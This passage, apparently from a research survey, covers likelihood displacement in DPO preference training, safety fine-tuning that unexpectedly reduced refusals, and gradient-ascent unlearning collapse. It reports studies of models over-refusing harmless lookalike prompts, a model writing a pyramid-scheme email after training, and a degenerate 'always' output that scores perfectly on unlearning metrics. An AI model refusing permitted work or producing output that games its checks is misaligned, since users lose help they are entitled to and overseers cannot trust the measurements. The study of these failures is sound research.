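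If the hidden vector is frozen, training on the same pair slightly raises the probability of No. *Unintentional Unalignment* proves that, when training on one pair of single tokens with the hidden vector frozen, the preferred token never loses probability. Training the model to prefer No to Yes also works as intended. The vector for No minus the vector for Yes is (8, 0), which points towards negative words, so the probability that Yes loses goes to No and Never.

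### Several training pairs

Training on other pairs in the dataset can also lower a preferred token's probability, because all prompts share the same output vectors. *Unintentional Unalignment* gives the conditions under which this happens for single-token responses, assuming that the hidden vectors of the two prompts have a positive dot product. In one set of prompts that the researchers checked, every such dot product was positive in all three models.

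Training on one preference pair can make another pair's preferred answer less likely. This happens most obviously when the token preferred for one prompt is dispreferred for another, but it can also happen when the pairs share no tokens. Suppose the model should answer "Paris" to one prompt, and another pair prefers "Sure" over "Yes". Training on the second pair also raises "Sure" and lowers "Yes" after the first prompt. If "Sure" was more likely than "Yes" there, it gains more probability than "Yes" loses, and "Paris" becomes slightly less likely. Each such pair has a small effect, but a dataset may contain thousands of them, which may help explain why earlier experiments found more displacement with more training examples.

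### Whole responses and the CHES score

In longer responses the text before each token differs between the two answers, so the hidden vectors differ as well. Under the free-vector simplification, the positions then affect each other only through the shared output vectors. The theory adds a term for every combination of a position $k$ in the preferred response and a position $k'$ in the dispreferred one:

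$$\alpha_{k,k'} \; h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}} \cdot h_{x,\,y^-_{<k'}}$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden vector after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the response. The coefficient $\alpha_{k,k'}$ is the dot product of the model's prediction errors at the two positions and lies between −2 and 2. When it is positive, similar hidden vectors lower the preferred response's probability. The corresponding terms for pairs of positions within the preferred response raise it. In terms of Ren and Sutherland's three factors, the prediction errors come from the softmax and loss terms, and the dot product of hidden vectors is the similarity term.

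The researchers found that most of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they examined. Setting them all to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \left( \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}} \right) \cdot \left( \sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|} h_{x,\,y^-_{<k'}} \right) - \left\lVert \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,\,y^+_{<k}} \right\rVert^2$$

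where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts that the preferred response will lose more probability. Computing the score takes only one run of the model over the data, with no training.

The score depends on the lengths of the responses. If every hidden vector were the same unit vector, a preferred response of 10 tokens and a dispreferred one of 15 would score 150 − 100 = 50, and swapping them would give 150 − 225 = −75. Real hidden vectors also tend to be partly aligned. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between hidden vectors of paired responses in one dataset were positive. *Unintentional Unalignment* therefore also defines a length-normalised version that replaces the sums with averages, which gives zero for both orderings in the example with identical vectors.

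CHES leaves out the output vectors. Two single-token responses to the same prompt have the same hidden vector, so their CHES score is always zero. No against Never and No against Yes therefore both score zero, although the two pairs have opposite effects on No in the illustration. CHES is suited to responses of many tokens, where the hidden vectors contain most of the information.

The theory is also less informative about which whole responses gain probability. The difference of the output vectors determines the ranking for single tokens, but the ranking for longer responses depends on coefficients whose signs are hard to predict, and the researchers leave this question open. Their results also describe only instantaneous changes during training and don't account for how a particular architecture computes its hidden vectors.

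### Low probability or similarity

Both theories use the same first-order calculation but study different parts of it. Ren and Sutherland derive the squeezing effect from a negative push alone, with frozen features, and the effect worsens when the target has low probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* analyzes the positive and negative pushes together and lets the hidden vectors move. In that analysis, the problem worsens when the target is similar to the response that training should keep. Ren and Sutherland consider the two accounts compatible and say that most of the conclusions agree, except on the role of squeezing.

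For a pair of single tokens, similarity explains better than squeezing why the preferred token loses probability. Squeezing raises the probability of the most likely output, but in the experiments with words like "No" and "Never", the preferred token usually was the most likely output and still lost probability. The cause is less clear for longer responses, because the cancellation is only partial once the texts diverge, and neither theory gives the amount of squeezing that remains.

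The two causes can also reinforce each other. In the illustration, a very small step lowers No only if Yes is at least about two-thirds as likely as Never, for a hidden vector of the same length. If Never were much likelier than Yes, lowering it would free enough probability for No to gain despite the resemblance. Lowering a rare target frees little probability, so there is less to offset the effect of the resemblance. CHES does not measure this interaction, because setting the coefficients to one removes the model's probabilities from the score.

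If low probability is the main problem, the trainer should use dispreferred responses that the model is already likely to write, but if the main problem is similarity, the trainer should drop pairs that the model represents alike. On-policy sampling helps with low probability but can make similarity worse, since two answers from the same model to the same prompt often resemble each other. *Unintentional Unalignment* reports such a case, in which a model trained on pairs of its own refusals began to refuse less.

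## Preference-training experiments that tracked where the probability went

Ren and Sutherland tested the squeezing account by recording the log-probabilities that language models assigned to many kinds of text during DPO. They drew 5,000 random preference pairs from each of the public datasets Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. The models were Pythia, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. These models are small and long out of date, so the pattern in the results matters more than the exact numbers.

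The researchers built a probe set of 14 kinds of response for 500 of the training prompts. It contained the two responses from the training pair, rewordings of them by the model and by ChatGPT, and the model's answer before fine-tuning. Some of ChatGPT's rewordings kept the meaning and changed the format, and others kept the format and changed the meaning. The set also had answers to other questions, an unrelated English sentence, and word sequences in scrambled order. At regular intervals during training, the researchers averaged the log-probability of each kind of response over the 500 prompts.

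### What fell and what rose

Text outside the training data can lose probability even without a negative gradient. During ordinary supervised training on the preferred responses, the log-probability of those responses kept rising. The log-probability of ChatGPT's rewordings rose slightly and then fell, while that of scrambled words fell throughout.

Off-policy DPO lowered the probability of nearly all the text in the probe set, including the preferred responses, which in some runs rose briefly first. Dispreferred responses fell faster than their rewordings, while preferred responses fell more slowly than their own rewordings. Rewordings of preferred responses also fell more slowly than rewordings of dispreferred ones, although the model had trained on neither. The upward push on preferred responses and the downward push on dispreferred ones therefore both spread to similar text, but this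 doesn't explain why unrelated text fell so quickly.

To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland examined every token position in each preferred response. They gave the model the preceding tokens and recorded the log-probability of whichever next token the model rated most likely. The sum of these values, a log-likelihood for the greedy choice, rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the training data). For a response of 100 tokens, the typical probability of the top token would have risen from about 0.32 to 0.53.

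Longer supervised training before DPO made the decline worse. The researchers ran DPO after zero, one and ten epochs of supervised training, with the same learning rate in both stages. Log-probabilities fell much faster once DPO began, and fastest after ten epochs. They attribute this to supervised training having made the distributions more peaked and the dispreferred responses less likely, both of which strengthen squeezing. Part of the decline could have a simpler cause, since a model that has nearly memorised its preferred responses has more probability to lose on them. That wouldn't explain why the log-probabilities of the scrambled words also fell faster.

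### What a probe set cannot show

A probe set includes only a tiny fraction of possible responses, so a decline in the probability of 14 kinds of response is compatible with a gain spread over many fluent answers outside the set. Some decline was also to be expected, because any change to a model lowers the average log-probability of text sampled from its earlier version.

The greedy measurement only partly closes this gap. It shows that next-token distributions became more peaked along the preferred responses. But the most likely tokens at successive positions don't form a response the model would write, because each is predicted from the preferred text rather than from the model's own previous choices. The most likely token at a position can also change during training, and the greedy log-likelihood rises in supervised training too, though more slowly.

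Every DPO update pushed the model toward the preferred response as well as away from the rejected one, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the negative push either. The researchers did not track on-policy DPO in the same way, because its training responses keep changing and a fixed probe set is poorly suited to that.

Falling log-probabilities are also a poor guide to answer quality. In a related test with Qwen1.5-1.8B, Ren and Sutherland had two language models judge answers to about 1,000 new questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the answers Qwen gave after four epochs of ordinary DPO to those of its supervised starting point in 67% of comparisons, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 64%. By this measure, DPO improved the model even as squeezing was under way.

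### Training on both responses first

The squeezing account suggests running supervised training on the dispreferred responses as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that DPO no longer pushes down responses to which the model already assigns low probability.

The four-output example shows why this can help. The target began at a probability of 0.01 and the top output at 0.90. Suppose supervised training first raises the target to 0.30 and lowers the top output to 0.61. A small negative step then lowers the log-probability of the 0.06 output by about 0.12 for each unit it lowers the target's, compared with 0.41 without the supervised training. This advantage shrinks as the target becomes unlikely again. But DPO's loss depends on how far a response has fallen since DPO began, so a response that starts higher can produce the required gap before it becomes very unlikely.

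Ren and Sutherland tested this remedy on Qwen1.5-1.8B with Anthropic-HH. They first ran two epochs of supervised training, either on the preferred responses alone (the baseline) or on both the preferred and dispreferred responses (the remedy), and then applied the same DPO stage to each model. With the remedy, the greedy log-likelihood dropped at the start of DPO, as expected if the dispreferred responses had become the most likely ones, and ended well below the baseline's. The log-likelihoods of the other tracked responses fell more slowly than in the baseline. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each judge preferred the model trained on both responses.

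| DPO epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the extra training made the model slightly worse, which is unsurprising since it had just learnt to imitate the worse answers. After DPO, the extra training helped, but the judges disagree about how much. With about 1,000 comparisons, chance alone moves these percentages by a point or two, so Claude's 51.5% after two epochs can't be distinguished from a tie. Both judges found the largest gain at four epochs.

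The comparison has two weaknesses. Adding the dispreferred responses doubled the number of supervised examples, so some of the gain may come from extra training on assistant-style text. The researchers also excluded degenerate answers, such as endlessly repeated phrases, from the judging. They attribute this repetition to squeezing and report that it was less common with the remedy, so excluding it probably understates the benefit.

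*Gradient-Gated DPO* later tested the same remedy on another model, Pythia-410M, with mixed results. The preferred responses, which DPO is supposed to promote, still fell by 12.2 log units, compared with 11.9 under ordinary DPO. A fall of 12 makes a response over 150,000 times less likely. The remedy did reduce the damage to unrelated text, as the squeezing account predicts, with a fall of 20.3 log units instead of 27.6.

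### Single prompts and single words

Probabilities are easier to follow when each response is a single token. *Unintentional Unalignment* used prompts that give a statement and ask whether the model agrees. The researchers chose pairs of words such as "Yes" and "No", ran one epoch of supervised training on the preferred word, and then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. They did this ten times per pair, with different prompts. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

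| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Yes and yes with a leading space |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, No with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Yes and yes with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
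| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, Yes with a leading space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, sure |

The largest drop in the table came when Llama-3-8B almost stopped producing the exact token "Yes", but the same word in lower case or with a space in front became notably more likely. The paper calls this kind of displacement benign, and calls it catastrophic when the probability goes to words with a different meaning. For example, training to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely. A large fall in a preferred response's log-probability therefore isn't enough to tell whether training has gone wrong.

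These tests rule out several explanations that other researchers had offered. Because they used one prompt and one-token answers, the drop can't come from conflicts between training examples or between positions in a long response. Similar drops also occurred without the supervised stage and with a different preference loss. Squeezing alone would not predict the drops, since the preferred word was usually the top output already.

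The harmful cases in the table all involve two words with similar meanings, which fits the explanation based on resemblance. For longer responses, the researchers tested the CHES score, their measure of how similarly a model represents the two responses in a pair, on subsets of 512 preference pairs. They report that it identified the pairs that contributed most to the decline in datasets such as UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, while edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) and the similarity of the responses' last-layer representations did not.

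This makes CHES a better tool than the two alternatives for choosing training data. The comparison doesn't show how much low probability contributes, because neither alternative measures how unlikely the dispreferred response was. To separate the two causes, an experiment would have to vary that probability while keeping the resemblance fixed.

### Weakening the push on unlikely responses

Two newer methods leave the dispreferred responses where they are and weaken the push on those the model already finds unlikely. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, applied the idea to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that takes images as well as text and is about 25 times the size of the largest Pythia model above. They multiply the dispreferred response's term in the DPO loss by a cooling weight:

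$$w_c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{\ell} - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token of the dispreferred response, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is the value of $\bar{\ell}$ at which the weight is one half, and $\tau$ sets how gradually the weight changes. DPO's weight also shrinks as the margin between the two responses grows, but Zhang and colleagues argue it shrinks too slowly for responses that are only moderately unlikely.

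Averaged over five runs, their model scored 74.6% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, against 71.1% for ordinary DPO and 71.8% for supervised training alone. On MMBench, a broader test of image understanding, it scored 89.6%, against 84.9% for ordinary DPO and 86.2% for supervised training alone. Ordinary DPO did no better on MMBench than the model before any fine-tuning. These results are consistent with uninformative negative examples causing harm, and they extend the evidence to a far larger model.

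The full recipe also differs from ordinary DPO in that it takes most dispreferred responses from the model's own samples and changes the supervised stage. Zhang and colleagues credit the cooling weight with most of the gain, based on tests that removed parts of the recipe.

The paper says its supervised stage keeps dispreferred responses from becoming too unlikely, but the printed formula penalises the model when those responses become too *likely*. Taken literally, the formula does the opposite of Ren and Sutherland's remedy. The benchmark scores may still be sound, but the printed formula can't produce them for the reason the paper gives.

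*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) uses nearly the same device, although it presents its gate as the first of its kind. The gate is

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha(s - \tau)\big)$$

and it multiplies the dispreferred response's term in the loss. In the sequence-level version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. With the default settings, the gate is one half when this mean is 0.10 and falls to 0.007 as the mean approaches zero. In the token-level version, $s$ is the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, and the gate never falls below 0.44, so it can only roughly halve the push.

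The paper compares both versions with other losses on Pythia-410M and Anthropic-HH. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's loss with one that is smallest at a fixed gap between the two responses, so it doesn't reward widening the gap beyond that point. Cal-DPO adds a fixed target for each response separately. The numbers are changes in log-probability from the supervised starting point.

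| Method | Preferred | Dispreferred | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| Supervised training on both, then DPO | −12.20 | −23.26 | −20.27 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO, sequence-level | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, token-level | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

Gating stops preferred responses from becoming less likely and almost stops unrelated text from doing so. Part of this effect comes from training less overall, since the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses grew by only 8.48 with the sequence-level gate, compared with 14.45 under DPO. IPO is a fairer comparison because its gap also grew by 8.48, and unrelated text lost 7.82 under IPO but 1.42 with the gate. However, any loss that stops rewarding an ever wider gap can provide most of the improvement over DPO, even if it ignores how unlikely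 the dispreferred response is.

The gate's success doesn't show that low probability was the cause. The gate would also help if the preferred response lost probability because it resembles the dispreferred one, since weakening the push against the dispreferred response also weakens its effect on similar responses. The fall in the probability of unrelated text is better evidence for squeezing, because that text has little in common with either response. Even there, a large total fall can be the sum of small changes over many tokens that were already very unlikely.

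The paper repeated the comparison on four models and two datasets, and the preferred responses gained probability with gating in all eight cases. Under ordinary DPO on Anthropic-HH, preferred responses fell by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B, so model size alone doesn't determine the effect. LLaMA-7B may have shown little squeezing because it learnt very little, as its dispreferred responses fell by only 0.88.

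Some of the paper's figures conflict. For the same model, dataset and amount of training, the preferred responses' fall under DPO is 4.84 in an appendix but 11.90 in the table. When the model is trained on both responses first, the reported gap is 8.86, but the two changes in the table imply 11.06. The direction of the gating result is the same throughout, so it is more reliable than any single value.

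The evidence that gating improves the answers is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models in all 32 comparisons, with win rates of 52.0% to 68.7%, but each comparison used only 30 prompts. The judges also based their choices on which answer was closer in meaning to a reference, and the closer answer is not always the better one. When asked to describe the sea, the DPO-trained model wrote "flat" more than 50 times in a row, and GPT-5.4 preferred this to the gated model's answer about making a 3D picture.

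### Whether updates on unlikely responses freeze

*Gradient-Gated DPO* argues that pushing down very unlikely responses does the most harm, but it describes such an update as effectively frozen in its logistic-regression simulation. The one-step calculation showed that these claims are compatible if the top class already held nearly all the probability.

Other details of the simulation don't fit this reading. The paper reports that the gate multiplied the learning rate by about 0.38 in this case. With the formula and settings it gives, that value requires a target probability of about 0.03, which is higher than the 0.02 each of the 50 classes would have in an even distribution. For a target at 0.00001, the level in Ren and Sutherland's version, the gate would have been nearly zero. The paper also says the gate kept the update effective, but a smaller learning rate can't restart a stalled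 update.

The language models showed nothing comparable to freezing. DPO lowered the probability of dispreferred responses by 26 log units and that of unrelated text by even more. DPO does slow down in another way, because the weight on its updates shrinks as the gap between the two responses widens. On Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH, the average weight fell by 43.5% over the first 4,500 training examples under ordinary DPO and by about 25% with gating. A smaller weight weakens both the downward push on the dispreferred response and the upward push on the preferred one. Gating slows the growth of the measured gap and so preserves some of the upward push, which may explain part of the preferred responses' recovery.

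## Safety fine-tuning experiments on refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with fraud, violence and other harm. Likelihood displacement is easier to judge here than in general preference training because a model either refuses a harmful request or complies, so researchers can count the refusals. In the best-known experiment, DPO training meant to increase refusals made two models refuse far less often.

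### Training that reduced refusals

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues trained two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests for testing refusals. They dropped the 15 of its 450 basic prompts that lacked human-labelled answers and trained on 85% of the rest, or about 370 prompts.

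Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If the labels differed, the refusal became the preferred response. If they matched, a separate reward model chose between the two, although choosing at random gave similar results. Each model then received one epoch of DPO on its own pairs, which was only about 12 updates at a batch size of 32.

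On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. The loss fell as expected, but the log-probability of the preferred responses also fell, by an average of 59 for Gemma and 48 for Llama. Training with IPO instead of DPO gave the same pattern.

One training prompt asked for an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme. In both of its original responses, Llama declined in nearly the same words and offered other help. After DPO, it wrote the email.

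### Why refusals lost probability

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. In these pairs, training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour the other, and the loss did not depend on how often the model complied. The invented numbers below show two possible results of preferring refusal A over refusal B.

| | Refusal A | Refusal B | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
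| After training, first possibility | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| After training, second possibility | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

Refusal A ends up ten times as likely as refusal B in both cases, so DPO's loss is the same. But the model refuses 77% of the time in the first case and 33% in the second.

The main cause here was the similarity between the two responses, not a low probability of the target. The target was sampled from the model itself and was often a good answer, so it was not unlikely in the sense that matters for squeezing, but it was very similar to the response that training was supposed to favour. As in the single-word tests, squeezing alone should have produced a different result, because the top output for most of these prompts was probably a refusal.

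Squeezing may still have contributed later in training. The probability of the preferred responses fell by about 50 log units while the gap between them and the dispreferred responses widened, so the dispreferred responses must have fallen further. By the end, the updates were pushing down text that had become very unlikely, and the experiment can't separate the two effects at that stage.

The pairs also contained little information about whether to refuse. If Llama refused in these samples at about the rate measured before training, at most about 9% of its pairs contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. At least a fifth contained two compliant answers, so even the preferred response was harmful.

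Razin and colleagues trained on each kind of matching pair separately to check whether these harmful pairs were responsible. Refusal rates dropped when both responses were refusals, which is the clearest evidence that the training backfired. They also dropped when both responses were compliant, although the earlier result in which preferring "No" over "Never" raised "Yes" might suggest that they would rise. The similarity theory can't readily predict such outcomes for whole responses.

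### Remedies

The researchers tested three changes to the training. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses and how the refusal rate changed.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
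| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose |

The length-normalised CHES similarity score was higher for pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers, so filtering mostly removed those pairs. Keeping 5% of the pairs left only about 18. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

Eighteen pairs fit in a single batch, so training on the filtered data may have consisted of one update. Less training could explain a smaller drop in refusals, but not a rise.

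The filter raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did, even though the supervised term's weight was tuned for the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. The preferred refusals became less likely with the filter and more likely with the supervised term. The probability they lost with the filter presumably went to other refusals, which would make this displacement benign. A likely weakness of the supervised term is that it raises the probability of the preferred response in every pair, even when that response complies with a harmful request.

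*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports that a supervised term largely kept preferred answers from losing probability. The study had no run without the term, so it can't show how much probability loss the term prevented.

The human-labelled pairs came with SORRY-Bench and contained answers by many other models. Each pair had a preferred refusal and a dispreferred compliant answer. These pairs are the experiment's closest test of penalising unlikely harmful answers, because models that mostly refuse would probably give another model's compliant answer a low probability. The preferred refusals became more likely and refusal rates held up. However, the researchers didn't report how likely the harmful answers were, and they used one-fifth of the learning rate used in the other runs, which would weaken any squeezing.

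*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two kinds of preferred refusal, using the model's own response as the dispreferred one. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning the model found them unlikely, and training towards them made the model refuse too often and lose earlier abilities. Neither problem appeared when the model wrote the preferred refusals itself, guided by a system prompt.

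The two findings are compatible. The SORRY-Bench experiment counted refusals only on unsafe prompts, where more refusals count as success, so it could not have shown whether the model also began to refuse harmless ones.

Other teams filter their pairs by how much the two responses differ in safety. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) requires a minimum gap between the responses' risk scores, on the grounds that pairs that differ only marginally give weak or misleading signals. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) samples four responses per prompt and uses a judge model to score their safety from 1 to 5. It keeps a pair only if the better response scores above 3 and the scores differ by at least 1. Such rules exclude pairs of equally safe refusals, but a pair scored 5 and 4 could still be two refusals that the model represents almost identically.

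### Later models and unlikely harmful answers

No one appears to have published a repeat of the refusal experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026. Researchers still observe likelihood displacement on other tasks. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts. *ACPO* (2026) reports it in a model that handles images and text, where the probability of the preferred responses rose at first and then fell after about 1,000 steps.

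Refusal training with DPO can also work as intended. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used 4,410 preference pairs to teach models to refuse harmful requests disguised as harmless ones. The attacks exploited the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Refusals improved in most of the models, although the best one, Llama-3.1-8B, still failed the strictest refusal measure on two-thirds of the attacks. DPO therefore doesn't always make a model less safe, and the SORRY-Bench result is best read as a warning about pairs that don't contrast safe and unsafe behaviour.

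The effects of safety training are less clear when it penalises harmful answers that the model would almost never write. Common methods don't use the probability of those answers to determine which response is preferred. According to *BSO* (2026), SafeDPO swaps the two responses in any pair where the preferred one is unsafe and the dispreferred one is safe. The swap depends only on the safety labels, so it treats a very unlikely harmful answer the same as a common one.

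A direct test would use the same harmful requests and preferred refusals, vary how likely the harmful answers are, and keep their similarity to the refusals fixed. No such test seems to have been published. The squeezing account would predict little immediate harm if the model's most likely output is a sound refusal, because probability would shift toward that refusal. The risk would be greater if the most likely output were another harmful answer.

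### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied this using Ren and Sutherland's theory of how a training step on one text changes a model's predictions about what follows another. Their example is "How to kill a python process", which asks about stopping a computer program but contains words that might appear in a violent request.

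The experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, with no negative gradient, so it isolates the effect of similarity. Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B were trained on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. As the models learnt to refuse the harmful prompts, they also refused more of the harmless prompts that looked similar, eventually over 20% of them. During the early and middle parts of training, the smallest model's probability of refusing even an ordinary prompt reached about 10%.

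Lu and colleagues then estimated the similarity term $K$ for 25 prompts of each kind. To keep the calculation manageable, they used only the first token of the response, which earlier research had found largely determines whether a model refuses. The similarity between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes was high and stayed fairly stable during training. They measured only the overall size of $K$, which does not show whether two predictions move in the same direction, but refusal rates rose on both kinds of prompt, which suggests that the predictions did.

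The proposed remedy adds a stage before safety training in which the model learns to represent harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes differently. This stage used 500 harmful prompts and 250 lookalikes. A contrastive loss at a middle layer pulled representations of the same kind of prompt together and pushed those of different kinds apart, while the later layers stayed frozen. Afterwards, the measured similarity between the two kinds was much lower.

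The table compares this remedy with standard safety training and with just adding the lookalikes to the supervised data. OR-Bench and PHTest are sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and the table shows the share of them that each model answered. The last column shows the share of safe responses to harmful prompts.

| Model and training | OR-Bench answered | PHTest answered | Safe responses |
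|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, standard | 72% | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, lookalikes added | 69% | 75% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, contrastive stage | 83% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 34% | 80% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, lookalikes added | 53% | 83% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive stage | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, standard | 59% | 85% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B, lookalikes added | 59% | 85% | 91% |
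| Llama-3-8B, contrastive stage | 85% | 90% | 91% |

The contrastive stage reduced unnecessary refusals in all three models with little loss of safety. It changed the similarity while the safety training that followed stayed the same, so this result is stronger evidence for the theory than the measurements of $K$ alone. The stage also had side effects. Llama's accuracy fell from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 56% to 51% on the harder part of ARC, another science test. Qwen2.5-7B improved on ARC, but a judge model chose its general answers over the standard version's in only 46% of comparisons.

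Preference training can also make a model refuse harmless prompts. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO raised the share of safe responses on one set of prompts from 86% to 94%, but it cut the model's answer rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from 92% to 81%. With a more standard way of choosing the preference pairs, the share of safe responses reached 100%, but the answer rate fell as low as 52%.

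Models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless borderline ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between the two refusal rates. The correlation doesn't establish the cause, but it means that a high refusal rate on harmful prompts is not enough to show that a model distinguishes them from harmless ones.

### Choosing what replaces a bad answer

Penalising a harmful answer does not specify which answer replaces it. The model could instead produce a refusal, safe advice, an irrelevant reply or a different harmful answer. The risk depends partly on how many of the alternatives are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics, where only a few of the possible responses are correct and DPO often reduces performance.

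A trainer who wants to suppress a behaviour therefore needs to provide a suitable replacement. The SORRY-Bench results suggest that the preferred answer should clearly differ in kind from the dispreferred one, and the Index SLM results suggest that it should be one the model can already produce. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) combines the two by sampling several responses from the model, preferring informative safe answers to short refusals, and discarding any prompt for which none of the samples is safe.

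Providing a good replacement in the data doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO, adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was at the start. *Rethinking DPO* points out that DPO-Positive's loss, like DPO's, is still lowest when the dispreferred response has almost no probability. The results of the filtered SORRY-Bench training illustrate that log-probabilities alone are not enough, so the trainer also has to sample new responses from the trained model, to both harmful and harmless requests, and read them. The same check is necessary when a developer tries to remove hazardous knowledge, because making one passage unlikely doesn't determine what the model will write instead.

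## Unlearning experiments in which the model breaks down

Gradient ascent unlearning removes the targeted text from a model, but it can leave the model unable to write a sentence. Much of the research on this failure uses TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learnt about them elsewhere, and researchers can compare the result with a copy trained without the authors to be forgotten.

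### Why gradient ascent overshoots

The forget text usually starts out likely because the model has memorised it. In one TOFU example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the tokens of the original answer had an average probability of 0.98. Gradient ascent pushes down a token's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so it pushes about 50 times as hard on a token that has fallen to 0.01 as on one still at 0.98.

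The unlearning objective has no lower bound, and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the model can keep reducing it by raising other tokens' logits as well as by lowering the target's. While the forget text is still likely, most of the probability it loses goes to plausible alternatives, which does little harm. Once another output has become the most likely, further training pushes down an already unlikely target in a peaked distribution, which produces the squeezing effect.

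Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this breakdown catastrophic collapse. They applied gradient ascent to Llama-2-7B-chat and tracked two scores. Model utility combines measures of how well the model answers questions about fictitious authors outside the forget set, real authors and general world knowledge. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forget set. They count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

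When the model had to forget 1% of authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell drastically. With 5% and 10%, forget quality never reached 0.05 before it fell. In the 5% test, utility quickly dropped to zero and the model wrote gibberish. A trainer can stop early, but the best moment to stop varied between cases without a clear pattern.

Shankar and colleagues cite a proof that gradient ascent systematically fails to make networks forget when they have more parameters than their data require. They also cite alternatives based on memorisation that unlearn roughly as well without the instability, so gradient ascent may not be necessary for unlearning.

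### A model that answers only "always"

Li and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.2 1B forget 10% of the TOFU authors, then asked about the professions of one author's parents. The original model had answered that the father was a mechanic and the mother a florist, but the unlearned model wrote "always" hundreds of times.

This answer got a perfect result on all three of the memory metrics they used, where lower scores mean stronger removal:

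- The probability of the original answer was 0.00.
- ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording the new answer shares, was 0.00.
- The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of wrong answers with that of a reworded correct one, was also 0.00 in the inverted form they used.

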